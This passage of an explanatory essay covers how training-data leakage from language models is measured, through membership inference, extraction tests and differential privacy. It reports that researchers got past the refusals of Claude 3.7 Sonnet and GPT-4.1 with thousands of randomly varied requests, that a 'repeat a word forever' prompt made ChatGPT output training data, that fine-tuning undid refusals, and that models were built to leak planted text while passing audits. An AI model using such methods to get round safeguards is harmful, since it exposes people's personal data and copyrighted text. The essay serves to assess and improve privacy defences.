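Shi and colleagues then swapped in members that didn't match the non-members, which changed the AUCs by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. An AUC from a badly matched benchmark can therefore be too high or too low, so nobody can correct it by assuming that it is too high.

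The average also covers large differences between kinds of text. The better attacks had an AUC of 0.50 on academic papers, 0.62 on both general web pages and logged chatbot conversations, and 0.88 on GSM8K, a curated set of school maths problems. On GSM8K, the five best attacks averaged 0.97 against the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and 0.99 against the same-sized version of its successor, OLMo 3. Repetition in the training data did not explain the high scores on GSM8K. Small, uniform collections may be easier to recognise. If so, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on records with a standard layout would face a higher risk of leakage, but Shi and colleagues did not test such data.

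### The strongest attack so far

All of these attacks use only the model under test, sometimes after fine-tuning it slightly. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is stronger and compares that model with many others. The attacker trains these reference models on random halves of a pool of texts, so about half of the models are trained on any given text. This gives two sets of scores for the text, one from models trained with it and one from models trained without it. The attacker then checks which set the target model's score fits better. This test is an experimental version of the comparison in the definition of differential privacy.

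Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run this attack, with 128 reference models for each target. The targets had between 10 million and one billion parameters. When each model was trained with one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between.

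The attack was more effective when a model trained on the same data more than once. Against one small model, its AUC was 0.62 after a single pass through the data and 0.74 after two passes through half as much. Against another, it reached 0.80 after ten passes. Long texts and texts that came late in training were also easier to detect.

Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently identified as members of one model's training data, and 713 were members. Half the pool were members, so an attacker's confidence that one of these texts was a member would have risen from 50% to 71%. For a private model with ε = 2, that figure could reach 88% in the worst case. The model in this test was trained with no privacy protection, yet its result was below the limit for a private one.

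None of those 713 members was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A low extraction rate therefore can't replace a membership test, or vice versa.

Training LiRA's reference models for a frontier model would mean repeating something like the original training run over a hundred times. Nobody outside a frontier developer could do this, and it would be too expensive even for the developer.

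### Books from commercial chatbots

The 50-token test doesn't work well on commercial models either, because developers train them to answer users instead of continuing a text, and outsiders usually can't see the probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got around both problems by trying to recover whole books. In August and September 2025, they tested four commercial models on 13 books. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, and the model had to produce the rest.

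They measured the share of the book's words that came out in the right order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
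| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% result may reflect its refusals more than what it memorized.

Each figure in the table comes from a single run with settings chosen separately for each model, so the table does not rank the models fairly. The book is also an extreme case. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of the text or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to memorize. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of each of three other books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700 words.

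The developers have not published their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues had to infer that the books were in it. As a control, they tried to extract a novel published at the end of July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and failed on every model. One control book is far too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but it's hard to think of an explanation other than training on the book when a model outputs thousands of consecutive words that match a novel almost exactly.

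The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

These results are weaker evidence about leakage of personal data, because copies of a bestseller and quotations from it appear all over the web, while the plumber's number appears on about a dozen pages.

### What developers publish

Some developers run the standard test themselves and publish the result with a new model. Papers by Cooper and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues both cite Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 and Google's 2024 report on Gemini as examples. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also has a section on memorization and privacy. The Cooper and Ahmed papers cite no such test by OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies publish none, since neither paper is a survey of system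 cards (the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks).

Extraction rates for 2026 frontier models are hard to find. Academic studies from that year mostly measured smaller open models, and the four commercial models in the book experiments date from 2025.

Even when a developer publishes a leakage rate, the rate depends heavily on which passages the developer tested. For VaultGemma, Google sampled about a million passages evenly across the training data and ran the 50-token test. It found no exact matches and no approximate matches within an edit distance of 10%.

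In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. The rate was 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but without differential privacy, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%.

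Both of VaultGemma's results are compatible with its guarantee, which weakens with every extra copy of a passage. The 7.6% may overstate memorization, because Diwan and colleagues had no matched controls and some of the passages may be predictable. But predictability can't explain every case, because VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, an effectively random string of characters.

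Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 simple prompts to VaultGemma, asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people the researchers could find online. The researchers do not treat this as proof of memorization because they could not check the training data. Many organizations build email addresses from employees' names, so a model that combines a common name with a real employer will sometimes produce a working address by chance.

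## What does a clean test result prove?

A clean leakage test shows only that certain attacks failed on certain texts, given the tester's access to the model. To conclude that the model does not leak, one must also assume, without support from the test result, that the untested texts resemble the tested ones, that no other attack would work, and that nobody will ever have better access than the tester.

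### A million passages and no matches

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages and found no exact or near matches. According to the *VaultGemma* report, the same test detected some memorization in every ordinary Gemma model, so the test can find leaks.

Suppose a share r of all training sequences would fail this test. If Google drew its million sequences at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − r)^1,000,000. That chance is 5% when r is about 3 in a million, and lower for any larger r. So we can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in a million sequences would fail. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the number that would fail could be anywhere from zero to about 38,000 at that confidence level.

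This estimate treats the million passages as a simple random sample, but they may not have been one. The report describes the samples as distributed uniformly across different corpora. If that means each corpus supplied the same number of passages regardless of its size, the largest corpora are under-represented. If one corpus made up half of the training data but supplied only 10,000 of the million passages, the 95% limit for that corpus alone would be 3 in 10,000, or about 1.9 million sequences.

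The estimate also counts only one test passage per sequence, but each sequence has room for ten 100-token passages, and the model might complete one and not the others. The limit is about 390,000 out of 130 billion when counted by passage. A larger sample would lower these limits only in proportion to its size. To lower the limit from 38,000 sequences to 100, Google would have had to test about 380 million sequences and again find nothing.

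Diwan and colleagues chose repeated passages and got VaultGemma to complete about 1,100 of them. This is consistent with Google's result, because even if each of those passages was in five training sequences, a random sample of a million sequences would have missed all of them about two times in three.

Testing the same passages again adds little information about the overall leakage rate. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Comma's leakage rate of about 2% has a 95% interval from 1.35% to 3.01%. The 9,988 continuations came from only about 1,000 prompts, and a passage that leaks once tends to leak again. If the continuations had been independent, the interval would have been about a third as wide.

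### Low averages and exposed individuals

An average leakage rate, however precise, doesn't show whether a model leaks one particular person's data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, studied Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 70B. The model had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages and less than 2% of the text in most of the 200 books tested individually, but practically all of Orwell's *1984*. One fully memorized book of average length adds about 0.0005 percentage points to the average.

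The gap can be even wider in membership inference. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) attacked image classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Across the whole dataset, the attack identified 4% of the members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the non-members. They then used 20,000 models to measure the attack's success on each image. At the same false positive rate, it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land.

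They also describe an imaginary program that outputs whether one chosen person is in its training data and reveals nothing else. That person has no privacy. Yet if the dataset has 50,000 records, the share of members that an attack identifies can exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points. The developer can lower that figure by adding more records, without giving that person any more privacy.

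Aerni and colleagues propose measuring leakage on the most exposed records. Finding those records takes thousands of training runs, so they suggest planting canaries that are about as exposed as the worst real case. For the image classifiers, they used 500 deliberately mislabelled photographs as canaries and needed only 64 models. Testing the 500 most exposed real photographs would have given a detection rate of 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. They also used canaries to test five privacy defences, with attacks adapted to each one, and found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluations had suggested.

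The method depends on choosing good canaries, and Aerni and colleagues say that nobody has a systematic way to do that for every defence. Choosing them may be harder for language models. An invented sentence containing a random number, planted once, is probably less exposed than a real phone number that appears on a dozen pages.

### Stronger attacks

Even a tester who checked every passage in the corpus would have used only some of the possible attacks. Cooper and colleagues, who developed the matched comparison for memorization claims, say that a passage's falling short of their threshold is not evidence against memorization. Their test limits the rate of false alarms but not of misses.

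That correctly describes what their test guarantees, but a failed attack can still be some evidence against memorization if the tester knows how often the attack works. Suppose the attack recovers 90% of memorized canaries, and the tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model memorized the plumber's page. If the attack fails on that page, the tester's estimate should drop to about 1%. This assumes that the page behaves like the canaries, which nobody can check without a better attack.

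ChatGPT initially produced a reassuring test result that did not last. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first used an existing attack that prompts a model with random snippets of web text. Only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output consisted of copied passages at least 50 tokens long, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat format.

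Then they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions it began producing other text, some of it copied from the training data. The leakage rate rose 150-fold, and $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 different passages of training data, including personal details of dozens of people. They discovered the flaw in July 2023, so a tester who had published the 0.02% figure a month earlier could have done the sampling and arithmetic correctly and still missed it. Testing other chatbots would not have revealed it either, because the attack worked on none of the others they tried.

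The standard extraction test can miss text that an attacker could extract, although Google's first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), calls it a reasonable upper bound. That description is plausible because a real attacker rarely has the exact 50 tokens that come before a secret. Nasr and colleagues had already found exceptions when they compared the test with random prompting on passages from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. Random prompting extracted 2,417 of the passages, and the standard test had missed 618 of those, about a quarter. They suspect that greedy decoding caused the misses, but they still consider the test a useful guide to what an attacker can extract.

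The number of attempts also matters when a model refuses. Ahmed and colleagues got past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 by sending random variations of one request, with altered capitals, shuffled words and look-alike characters. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the attack needed 258 variations for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. A tester who stopped after 200 would have recorded both models as safe from it. Because this simple attack worked, the researchers did not try more sophisticated ones.

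Testers can sometimes see that an attack has reached its limit. When Hayes and colleagues increased the number of reference models in their membership attack from one to eight, its AUC rose by 13%. Increasing the number from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so more compute would hardly have improved that attack. A different attack might still do better. Earlier, weaker membership attacks on language models had often done no better than guessing, and nobody knew whether the attacks were poor or the models were safe.

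Testing is least reliable when the developer wants to hide a leak. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, built models that reproduce planted text word for word when given one particular prompt but pass the standard audits, which measure how well a model predicts the text. None of the audits they tried detected every planted leak.

### Filters and near copies

Some developers block any output that matches training data exactly. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option that withholds suggestions if they share about 150 characters with public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this option with a famous function from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped when they gave it the start of the original function, but when they translated the variable names into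 French, it wrote the rest with French names.

They then built a stricter filter for other models. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a run of words from the training data above a chosen length. If so, the filter makes the model choose another token. This prevents all exact copying of such runs, but the models still produced near copies, with a misspelling, different punctuation, or "&" in place of "and".

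A test that counts exact matches can't reveal this problem, because the test and the filter define a leak the same way. The filtered model would score zero however much it leaked. A phone number can be shorter than ten tokens, so if the filter blocked runs of ten tokens, the model could still print the plumber's number correctly as long as the words around it differed from the original page.

Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorization in models without a filter when they also counted near copies, though they warn that their measure may include passages a human reader would not call copies. In Google's first Gemma report, the increase was about 50%. In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues found some passages that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but reproduced with small changes more than 85% of the time.

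Tests for personal data depend on definitions in the same way. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that Google found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorized, and concludes only that the rate is "below our detection thresholds". This is a better result than for the first Gemma model, whose memorized outputs included some potentially personal data. But Google applied its detector for personal information only to outputs already classed as memorized, so the test would miss the plumber's correct number if a model gave it in a newly worded sentence.

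### Changes after release

Developers often let customers fine-tune a model, which can undo the training that made it refuse. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave GPT-4o plot summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books and asked it to write the passages. It never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to turn plot summaries into the text of Haruki Murakami's novels. These models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by other authors, including single passages of more than 460 words.

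Those percentages make the copying look more continuous than it was. A word counted as copied if it was in a run of at least five matching words in any of 100 attempts per excerpt, and about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine. Still, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

The models had probably memorized the books in pretraining. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues also found that the original Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a lot of text and the chat version very little, but fine-tuning the chat version restored most of the copying. The clean result for GPT-4o therefore held for people using the ordinary chatbot, but not for customers who could fine-tune the model.

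VaultGemma's guarantee, by contrast, still holds after fine-tuning on unrelated text.

### What testing can establish

No developer has published a formal guarantee covering all of a frontier model's training data, but anyone with an account can test such a model by attacking it. Testing also measures the product people use. A proof about training covers the weights but not the refusals, filters and hidden instructions that a company adds later, which also affect what users see.

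Testing can also measure leakage in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compares several kinds of prompt, from no prompt to the exact opening of a training passage. A developer needs the results for ordinary prompts to know how often customers will receive copied text by accident. Results for prompts taken from training text are more relevant to deliberate extraction.

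Tests can catch leaks that a guarantee permits. VaultGemma's generic bound places no limit on heavily repeated text, but Diwan and colleagues could measure how often the model reproduces it. A developer who relied only on the proof would not know about those leaks, which may be the ones users are most likely to come across.

A test can even support an exact upper bound if the claim specifies the attacker narrowly enough. A tester who has the weights can calculate the probability that a given prompt makes the model output the plumber's number, adding up the probabilities of the different ways of writing it. Suppose this total is at most one in a trillion for each of 1,000 prompts. An attacker who tries each of these prompts a million times then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of getting the number. This bound has no sampling error and doesn't require private training. It doesn't cover an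 attacker who uses other prompts, reads the model's probabilities directly or fine-tunes the model.

A developer could also remove the sampling error by testing the whole corpus. This would replace the limit of 38,000 with an actual count of extractable passages, though only for this attack and one way of dividing up the corpus. Greedy decoding reproduces a passage if and only if each correct token is the model's most probable choice, so a developer can check by running the true text through the model once. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, one pass over VaultGemma's corpus would take about 2.6 × 10²² operations, or 8% of the compute that Google used to train the model. For an ordinary model that sees its corpus only once in training, one pass would take about a third of the training compute.

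Statistical offices have long based data releases on measured risk. Jarmin and colleagues note that US federal agencies have acknowledged since 1978 that any release based on confidential data carries some risk of disclosure. The Census Bureau runs more than 100 recurring censuses and surveys, and many of its protection methods have no formal guarantee. For the 2010 census, it swapped data between records and kept the method's details secret.

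This practice is a precedent for accepting a small measured risk, but offices have advantages that model developers lack. An office can check every record and fix any problem before it publishes the table, and it can keep its most detailed data in secure research centres. A developer that finds a leak has to retrain the model or filter its output, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

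The offices' experience is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Jarmin and colleagues say that claims of no breaches so far are often demonstrably false, and that many breaches go unreported because an attacker exploiting one has no reason to reveal it. The Census Bureau investigates suspected breaches but generally does not confirm them publicly, and one international data archive forbids users even to allege that they have identified someone. Public knowledge of leaks from language models is similarly incomplete, since much of it comes from researchers who chose to publish what they found.

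## Does a guarantee with a large epsilon still need testing?

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that differential privacy mostly fails to make leakage tests unnecessary, which is the main advantage a privacy model is supposed to offer. At ε = 0, the output reveals nothing about the data, so it is useless. At small ε (1 or less), they think the noise still ruins most data releases. At large ε, the output is useful again, but the guarantee is so weak that any real protection comes from the noise, and that protection has to be measured. The developer therefore distorts the output with noise and still has to test for leakage.

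They make an exception for differential privacy's original purpose, in which analysts query a database and get noisy statistics back. They also point out that k-anonymity, unlike differential privacy with a large epsilon, still gives a meaningful guarantee at every k above 1, because it limits the chance of re-identification to 1/k.

In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) point out that a randomized answer to a yes-or-no question can satisfy ε = 8 and still be true 99.97% of the time. They call it deceptive to label models trained with an ε this large differentially private. They argue that developers of these models are just adding noise, a 40-year-old technique, and seldom check how well it works.

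Part of their case rests on a loose limit. They measure an attack by its advantage, the share of members it finds minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags, and cite a proof that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This limit is useless once ε passes 0.69, because no advantage can exceed 1. But the definition of differential privacy also implies a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.76 at ε = 2 and 0.9993 at ε = 8. So they are right about membership at ε = 8 but not at ε = 1. The 2025 paper also goes too far when it says that any ε above zero makes testing necessary, because the limit of 0.46 at ε = 1 holds without testing, even though it allows some leakage.

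### The epsilons people use

*Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) surveyed 140 deployments. The median ε was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in a sample of academic papers. Google's Gboard uses ε = 4.79 for next-word prediction, and Apple's Photos uses ε = 1 for picking key photos.

Some of these values understate the total ε, because the survey gives ε per day where it can for systems that collect data continuously. A daily ε of 2.7 comes to 81 over a 30-day month by simple addition.

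The critics cite higher values of ε, including 6 to 43 for Apple's data collection in the 2010s and more than 50 in a US Census Bureau document. Del Vasto Terrientes, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez conclude in a 2025 conference talk, *Critical analysis of real-world Differential Privacy applications from the last decade*, that most deployments use weak or unsafe parameters. That conclusion depends on the threshold for "unsafe", which nobody has settled. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) calls for a precise definition of a small ε, because without one a developer can use the term "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that isn't there. Khavkin and Toch found that some organizations choose ε arbitrarily, while others follow common practice, a regulation, or whatever keeps the data useful.

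For language models, VaultGemma's ε of 2 is low by these standards. Research on private fine-tuning often uses 8.

### What the bounds still rule out

Cyffers (2025) replies in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that judging ε by yes-or-no questions is too pessimistic. Suppose the secret is someone's favourite emoji, out of 3,790. Randomized response then gives the true emoji with probability e^ε/(3,789 + e^ε) and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. At ε = 8, the answer is true 44% of the time, compared with 99.97% for a yes-or-no question. Reaching 75% requires an ε of about 9.3.

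Membership is the first thing a large ε fails to protect, because it is always a yes-or-no question. By Kazan and colleagues' formula, an attacker could go from 2% to 98% sure that a sequence was in the corpus at ε = 8. Reconstructing a secret is harder because the attacker has to pick one value out of many. The maximum chance of success grows in proportion to e^ε, but for a random nine-digit number at ε = 8 it is still about 3 in a million if δ is tiny.

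This limit gives no protection once ε reaches the natural logarithm of the number of possible values, which is 9.2 for four unknown digits and 20.7 for nine. At ε = 50, the theorem therefore protects neither membership nor the phone number. It would still protect a random 128-bit encryption key, for which the limit is little more than δ.

The trade-off curve gives tighter limits than ε and δ alone. For Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 8 corresponds to a μ of about 1.66, and ε = 50 to about 6.7. The table shows the highest success rates that each description allows:

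| What the attacker guesses | ε = 8, from ε and δ | ε = 8, from the curve | ε = 50, from ε and δ | ε = 50, from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, starting from 50% | 99.97% | 80% | no limit | 99.96% |
| Four random digits | 30% | 2% | no limit | 99.8% |
| Nine random digits | 13 in a million | 7 in a million | no limit | 75% |

At ε = 8, using the curve gives a fairly good guarantee for four digits instead of a weak one. The 80% is an average, though, and an attacker could occasionally be much surer than that. At ε = 50, the curve hardly improves the guarantee. A developer can claim the better figures only if it publishes the curve and the training noise really behaves this way.

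So Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez's argument holds only for some secrets. A developer with ε = 8 doesn't need to test whether an attacker can recover a long random number that appears in one sequence, but without testing can't say much about whether an attacker can tell if particular data was in the training set.

### Accuracy and leakage at different epsilons

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues trained small image classifiers at nine values of ε and attacked each one. These are some of their results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for the CIFAR-10 photographs:

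| Target ε | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attacker's advantage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.1% | 0.58 | 67.4% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 0.19 | 49.9% | 0.10 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 0.19 | 44.0% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 90.9% | 0.15 | 37.8% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 85.1% | 0.20 | 26.6% | 0.12 |

They conclude that a safe ε reduces accuracy too much, but their experiment probably exaggerates the reduction for a small ε. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the accuracy lost at ε = 1 was already lost at a target of 1,000, where the noise is slight. Clipping may explain some of this, and so may the small batches. Averaging over only 100 images leaves far more noise than averaging over VaultGemma's half a million sequences.

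Differential privacy still reduces accuracy. Cyffers, who defends it, gives about 90% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs for the best ordinary models and 39.2% for a fully private one at ε = 8. The loss can be much smaller when a model needs to learn little from the private data, as in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment.

The leakage columns are more surprising because any amount of private training sharply reduced the attacker's advantage, but the value of ε made no visible difference. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues take this as evidence that the noise reduces leakage and the guarantee adds no further protection.

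However, the figures in the bottom row can't be entirely leakage, because the guarantee at that setting limits the advantage to about 0.06 and the measured values were 0.20 and 0.12. Each figure is the best result from many attacks on many subsets of the data, and the best of many tries will look like a success by chance alone. If chance contributes 0.1 or more to every figure, the experiment can't distinguish ε = 1 from ε = 1,000. It does show that private training removed most of the leakage these attacks could find.

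### The 2026 benchmark

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They mainly fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model trained on the Pile, on six datasets at ε = 0.1, at ε = 8 and without a privacy guarantee. Four of the datasets, including Enron emails and computer code, came from the Pile or closely resembled it. The other two, German Wikipedia articles and summaries of chat dialogues, did not. The privacy unit was a passage of 256 tokens.

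They tried four ways of fine-tuning, including LoRA and training all the weights, and adjusted the settings so that the models ended with similar losses. The attack compares how well the fine-tuned model and a reference model predict a passage, then checks whether the difference is unusual for text of that kind. The strongest version uses a shadow model as the reference, which the attacker fine-tunes in the same way on other passages from the same dataset. A more realistic version uses the public Pythia model.

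The table shows average AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing. The last row is the highest AUC that ε allows, e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which follows from a bound that de Fondeville sets out:

| Reference model | Fine-tuning text | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | Like the Pile | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Shadow model | Unlike the Pile | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Public Pythia 1B | Like the Pile | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
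| Public Pythia 1B | Unlike the Pile | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Highest AUC allowed | | 1.00 | 0.9997 | 0.525 |

Leakage generally falls as ε falls, but a customer who knows only that ε is 8 cannot predict how much a model will leak. At that ε, on text like the Pile, the average AUC with a shadow model ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 depending on the fine-tuning method. It was 0.91 for a slightly larger Pythia model and 0.72 for a much smaller model from another family.

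Marek and colleagues conclude that sensitive data need an ε below 0.1. Their results don't really support that threshold, because the AUCs for attacks with a shadow model are above the theoretical limit at ε = 0.1. One AUC was 0.80, for a model with all its weights trained on computer code. If the guarantee held, something other than the leakage of single passages must have raised the AUC, perhaps general differences between the passages used for the target model and those used for the shadow model. Or the guarantee may not have held, perhaps because the training code had a mistake or because the stated ε leaves out the privacy loss from searching for good settings.

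They also planted canaries, which were short prefixes attached to 1% of the training passages, and ranked each one against 256 similar prefixes that the model had never seen. The score, called exposure, is 8 if the true canary always comes first and about 1.44 if the model has learned nothing about it. For random prefixes on text like the Pile, the average was 4.67 without privacy and 1.57 at ε = 8. The theorem doesn't explain that drop, because with so few candidates, ε = 8 would allow an attacker to pick the right one every time.

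At ε = 0.1 the average rose to 2.05, mostly because of the models with all their weights trained. Those models also had some of the odd AUCs, so a fault in those runs is more likely.

### Why noise can work when the theorem doesn't

If the census office publishes a noisy count of 52-year-old women at ε = 8, the standard method adds so little noise that rounding the published figure gives the exact count 98% of the time. A reader who knows about the other 522 women can then tell whether Jessie is in the data, but a reader who is unsure about 20 of them learns almost nothing about her, because that uncertainty obscures her presence more than the noise does.

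Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker who knows every training record but one, and most real attackers know less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) defines privacy against an attacker who knows roughly what kind of data went into the training set but isn't certain of any single record. This definition limits what the attacker can learn on average over all the training sets that might have been used, so the same model can have a large ε under the usual definition and a small one under this one.

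DP-SGD's accounting is also cautious, because it assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update. Clipping and noise also make it harder for a model to fit oddities in its training data, and membership attacks usually exploit that fit. Ordinary methods of reducing overfitting can have the same effect. When Blanco-Justicia and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model with two of these methods and without differential privacy, the attacker's advantage fell from 0.64 to 0.10 and accuracy rose from 67% to 72%.

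The methods against overfitting are still not a substitute for differential privacy. The attacks measured average success over groups of images, and Aerni and colleagues later showed that averages can greatly understate the risk to the most exposed records. Private training at ε = 1 limits the risk for every record, which those methods don't do for any record.

Protection that depends on an attacker's ignorance also weakens as the attacker learns more. If someone later publishes the names of the other 522 women, Jessie loses her protection although the census figure hasn't changed. Similarly, an attacker who obtains most of a hospital's fine-tuning data is much closer to the one in the theorem. Results also differ between attacks. *Stolen Memories* (2019), which tested an attacker with access to a model's internal workings, found that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for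 granted". A developer who relies on this kind of protection has to demonstrate it experimentally, and the result applies only to the models and attacks tested.

### Would another privacy model do better?

For data releases, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer probabilistic k-anonymity, which is defined directly as a limit of 1/k on the chance of re-identifying someone. One way to achieve it is to sort the records into groups of at least k similar people and shuffle the identifying details, such as age and postcode, within each group. Every column keeps the same values, so its average and variance don't change.

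A hospital could shuffle a patient table this way and train a model on the result. The 1/k limit would carry over to the model, because no later processing can improve the intruder's chance of a correct link. Like ordinary k-anonymity, though, the shuffling wouldn't hide a diagnosis that a whole group shares.

This probably wouldn't work for web text, because a web page has no columns to shuffle, and swapping phone numbers between similar plumbers would teach the model wrong numbers.

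The limit also fails when releases overlap. Suppose a patient appears in two tables, each with k = 3. If the patient's two groups share no one else, an intruder can identify the patient by comparing them. Cyffers thinks anyone who proposes an alternative to differential privacy should have to address this problem. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez acknowledge it and accept that no other privacy model handles repeated releases better than differential privacy.

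Two variants of differential privacy need less noise. One of them, individual differential privacy, compares only the actual dataset with its neighbours, instead of every possible pair of neighbours. This helps with a statistic like the median income. In some imaginary dataset, one person could move the median by millions, but in the real one the middle incomes are probably close together, so a little noise is enough.

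Individual differential privacy would help DP-SGD much less, because clipping already limits each sequence's effect to C. The real corpus has neighbours that contain a very odd page whose gradient reaches that limit, so the noise would have to stay about the same. Individual differential privacy also doesn't protect groups against membership disclosure, which is a serious loss when the plumber's number appears on a dozen pages.

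Metric differential privacy replaces ε with ε times the distance between two records, so it hides small differences better than large ones. With ε = 1 per kilometre, for example, a published location is at most 2.7 times as likely to come from one house as from another a kilometre away. For two places ten kilometres apart, the factor can be 22,000, so the release hides a person's street but not their city.

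This could suit text, because many people would mind a model revealing their phone number more than revealing that their page was in the corpus. If distance means the number of changed words, two versions of the plumber's page that differ only in the phone number are very close, so the guarantee would make them hard to tell apart. But the developer would have to prove that similar pages have similar effects on training. Changing one digit in a page can change its gradient a lot, and clipping limits only the gradient's length. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez don't test either variant, or probabilistic k-anonymity, in model training.

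## Can an outsider check that a stated guarantee is true?

A proof that DP-SGD satisfies ε = 2 applies to the algorithm on paper. It covers a finished model only if the developer's program followed the algorithm, which an outsider can't tell from the weights. An outsider's audit of the training may prove the stated ε false, but confirming that ε requires access to the training itself or some proof of what happened in it.

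### Errors the theorem does not cover

A common error is to shuffle the training data but report the ε for random sampling. VaultGemma's ε of 2 relies on random sampling. Many programs instead shuffle the data once per pass and cut it into equal batches, which is faster. Every sequence then appears exactly once per pass, so the calculation for random sampling no longer applies. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, another paper from 2024, Chua and colleagues call this error common practice and show that the gap between the two methods' ε values can be substantial. For a shuffled run with VaultGemma's noise and four passes, the safe figure would be the ε of about 25 that holds when the attacker knows which steps used a sequence.

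A program can also add the wrong noise. A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a key, and the same key always gives the same numbers. If a program reuses a key in two steps, it adds identical noise to both, and an attacker who sees both updates can cancel the noise by subtracting one from the other. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a code change in Google's JAX software that concerned reused keys in differentially private code. It also cites a version of the Sparse Vector Technique, a standard building block, that was less private than claimed because the proof behind it was flawed.

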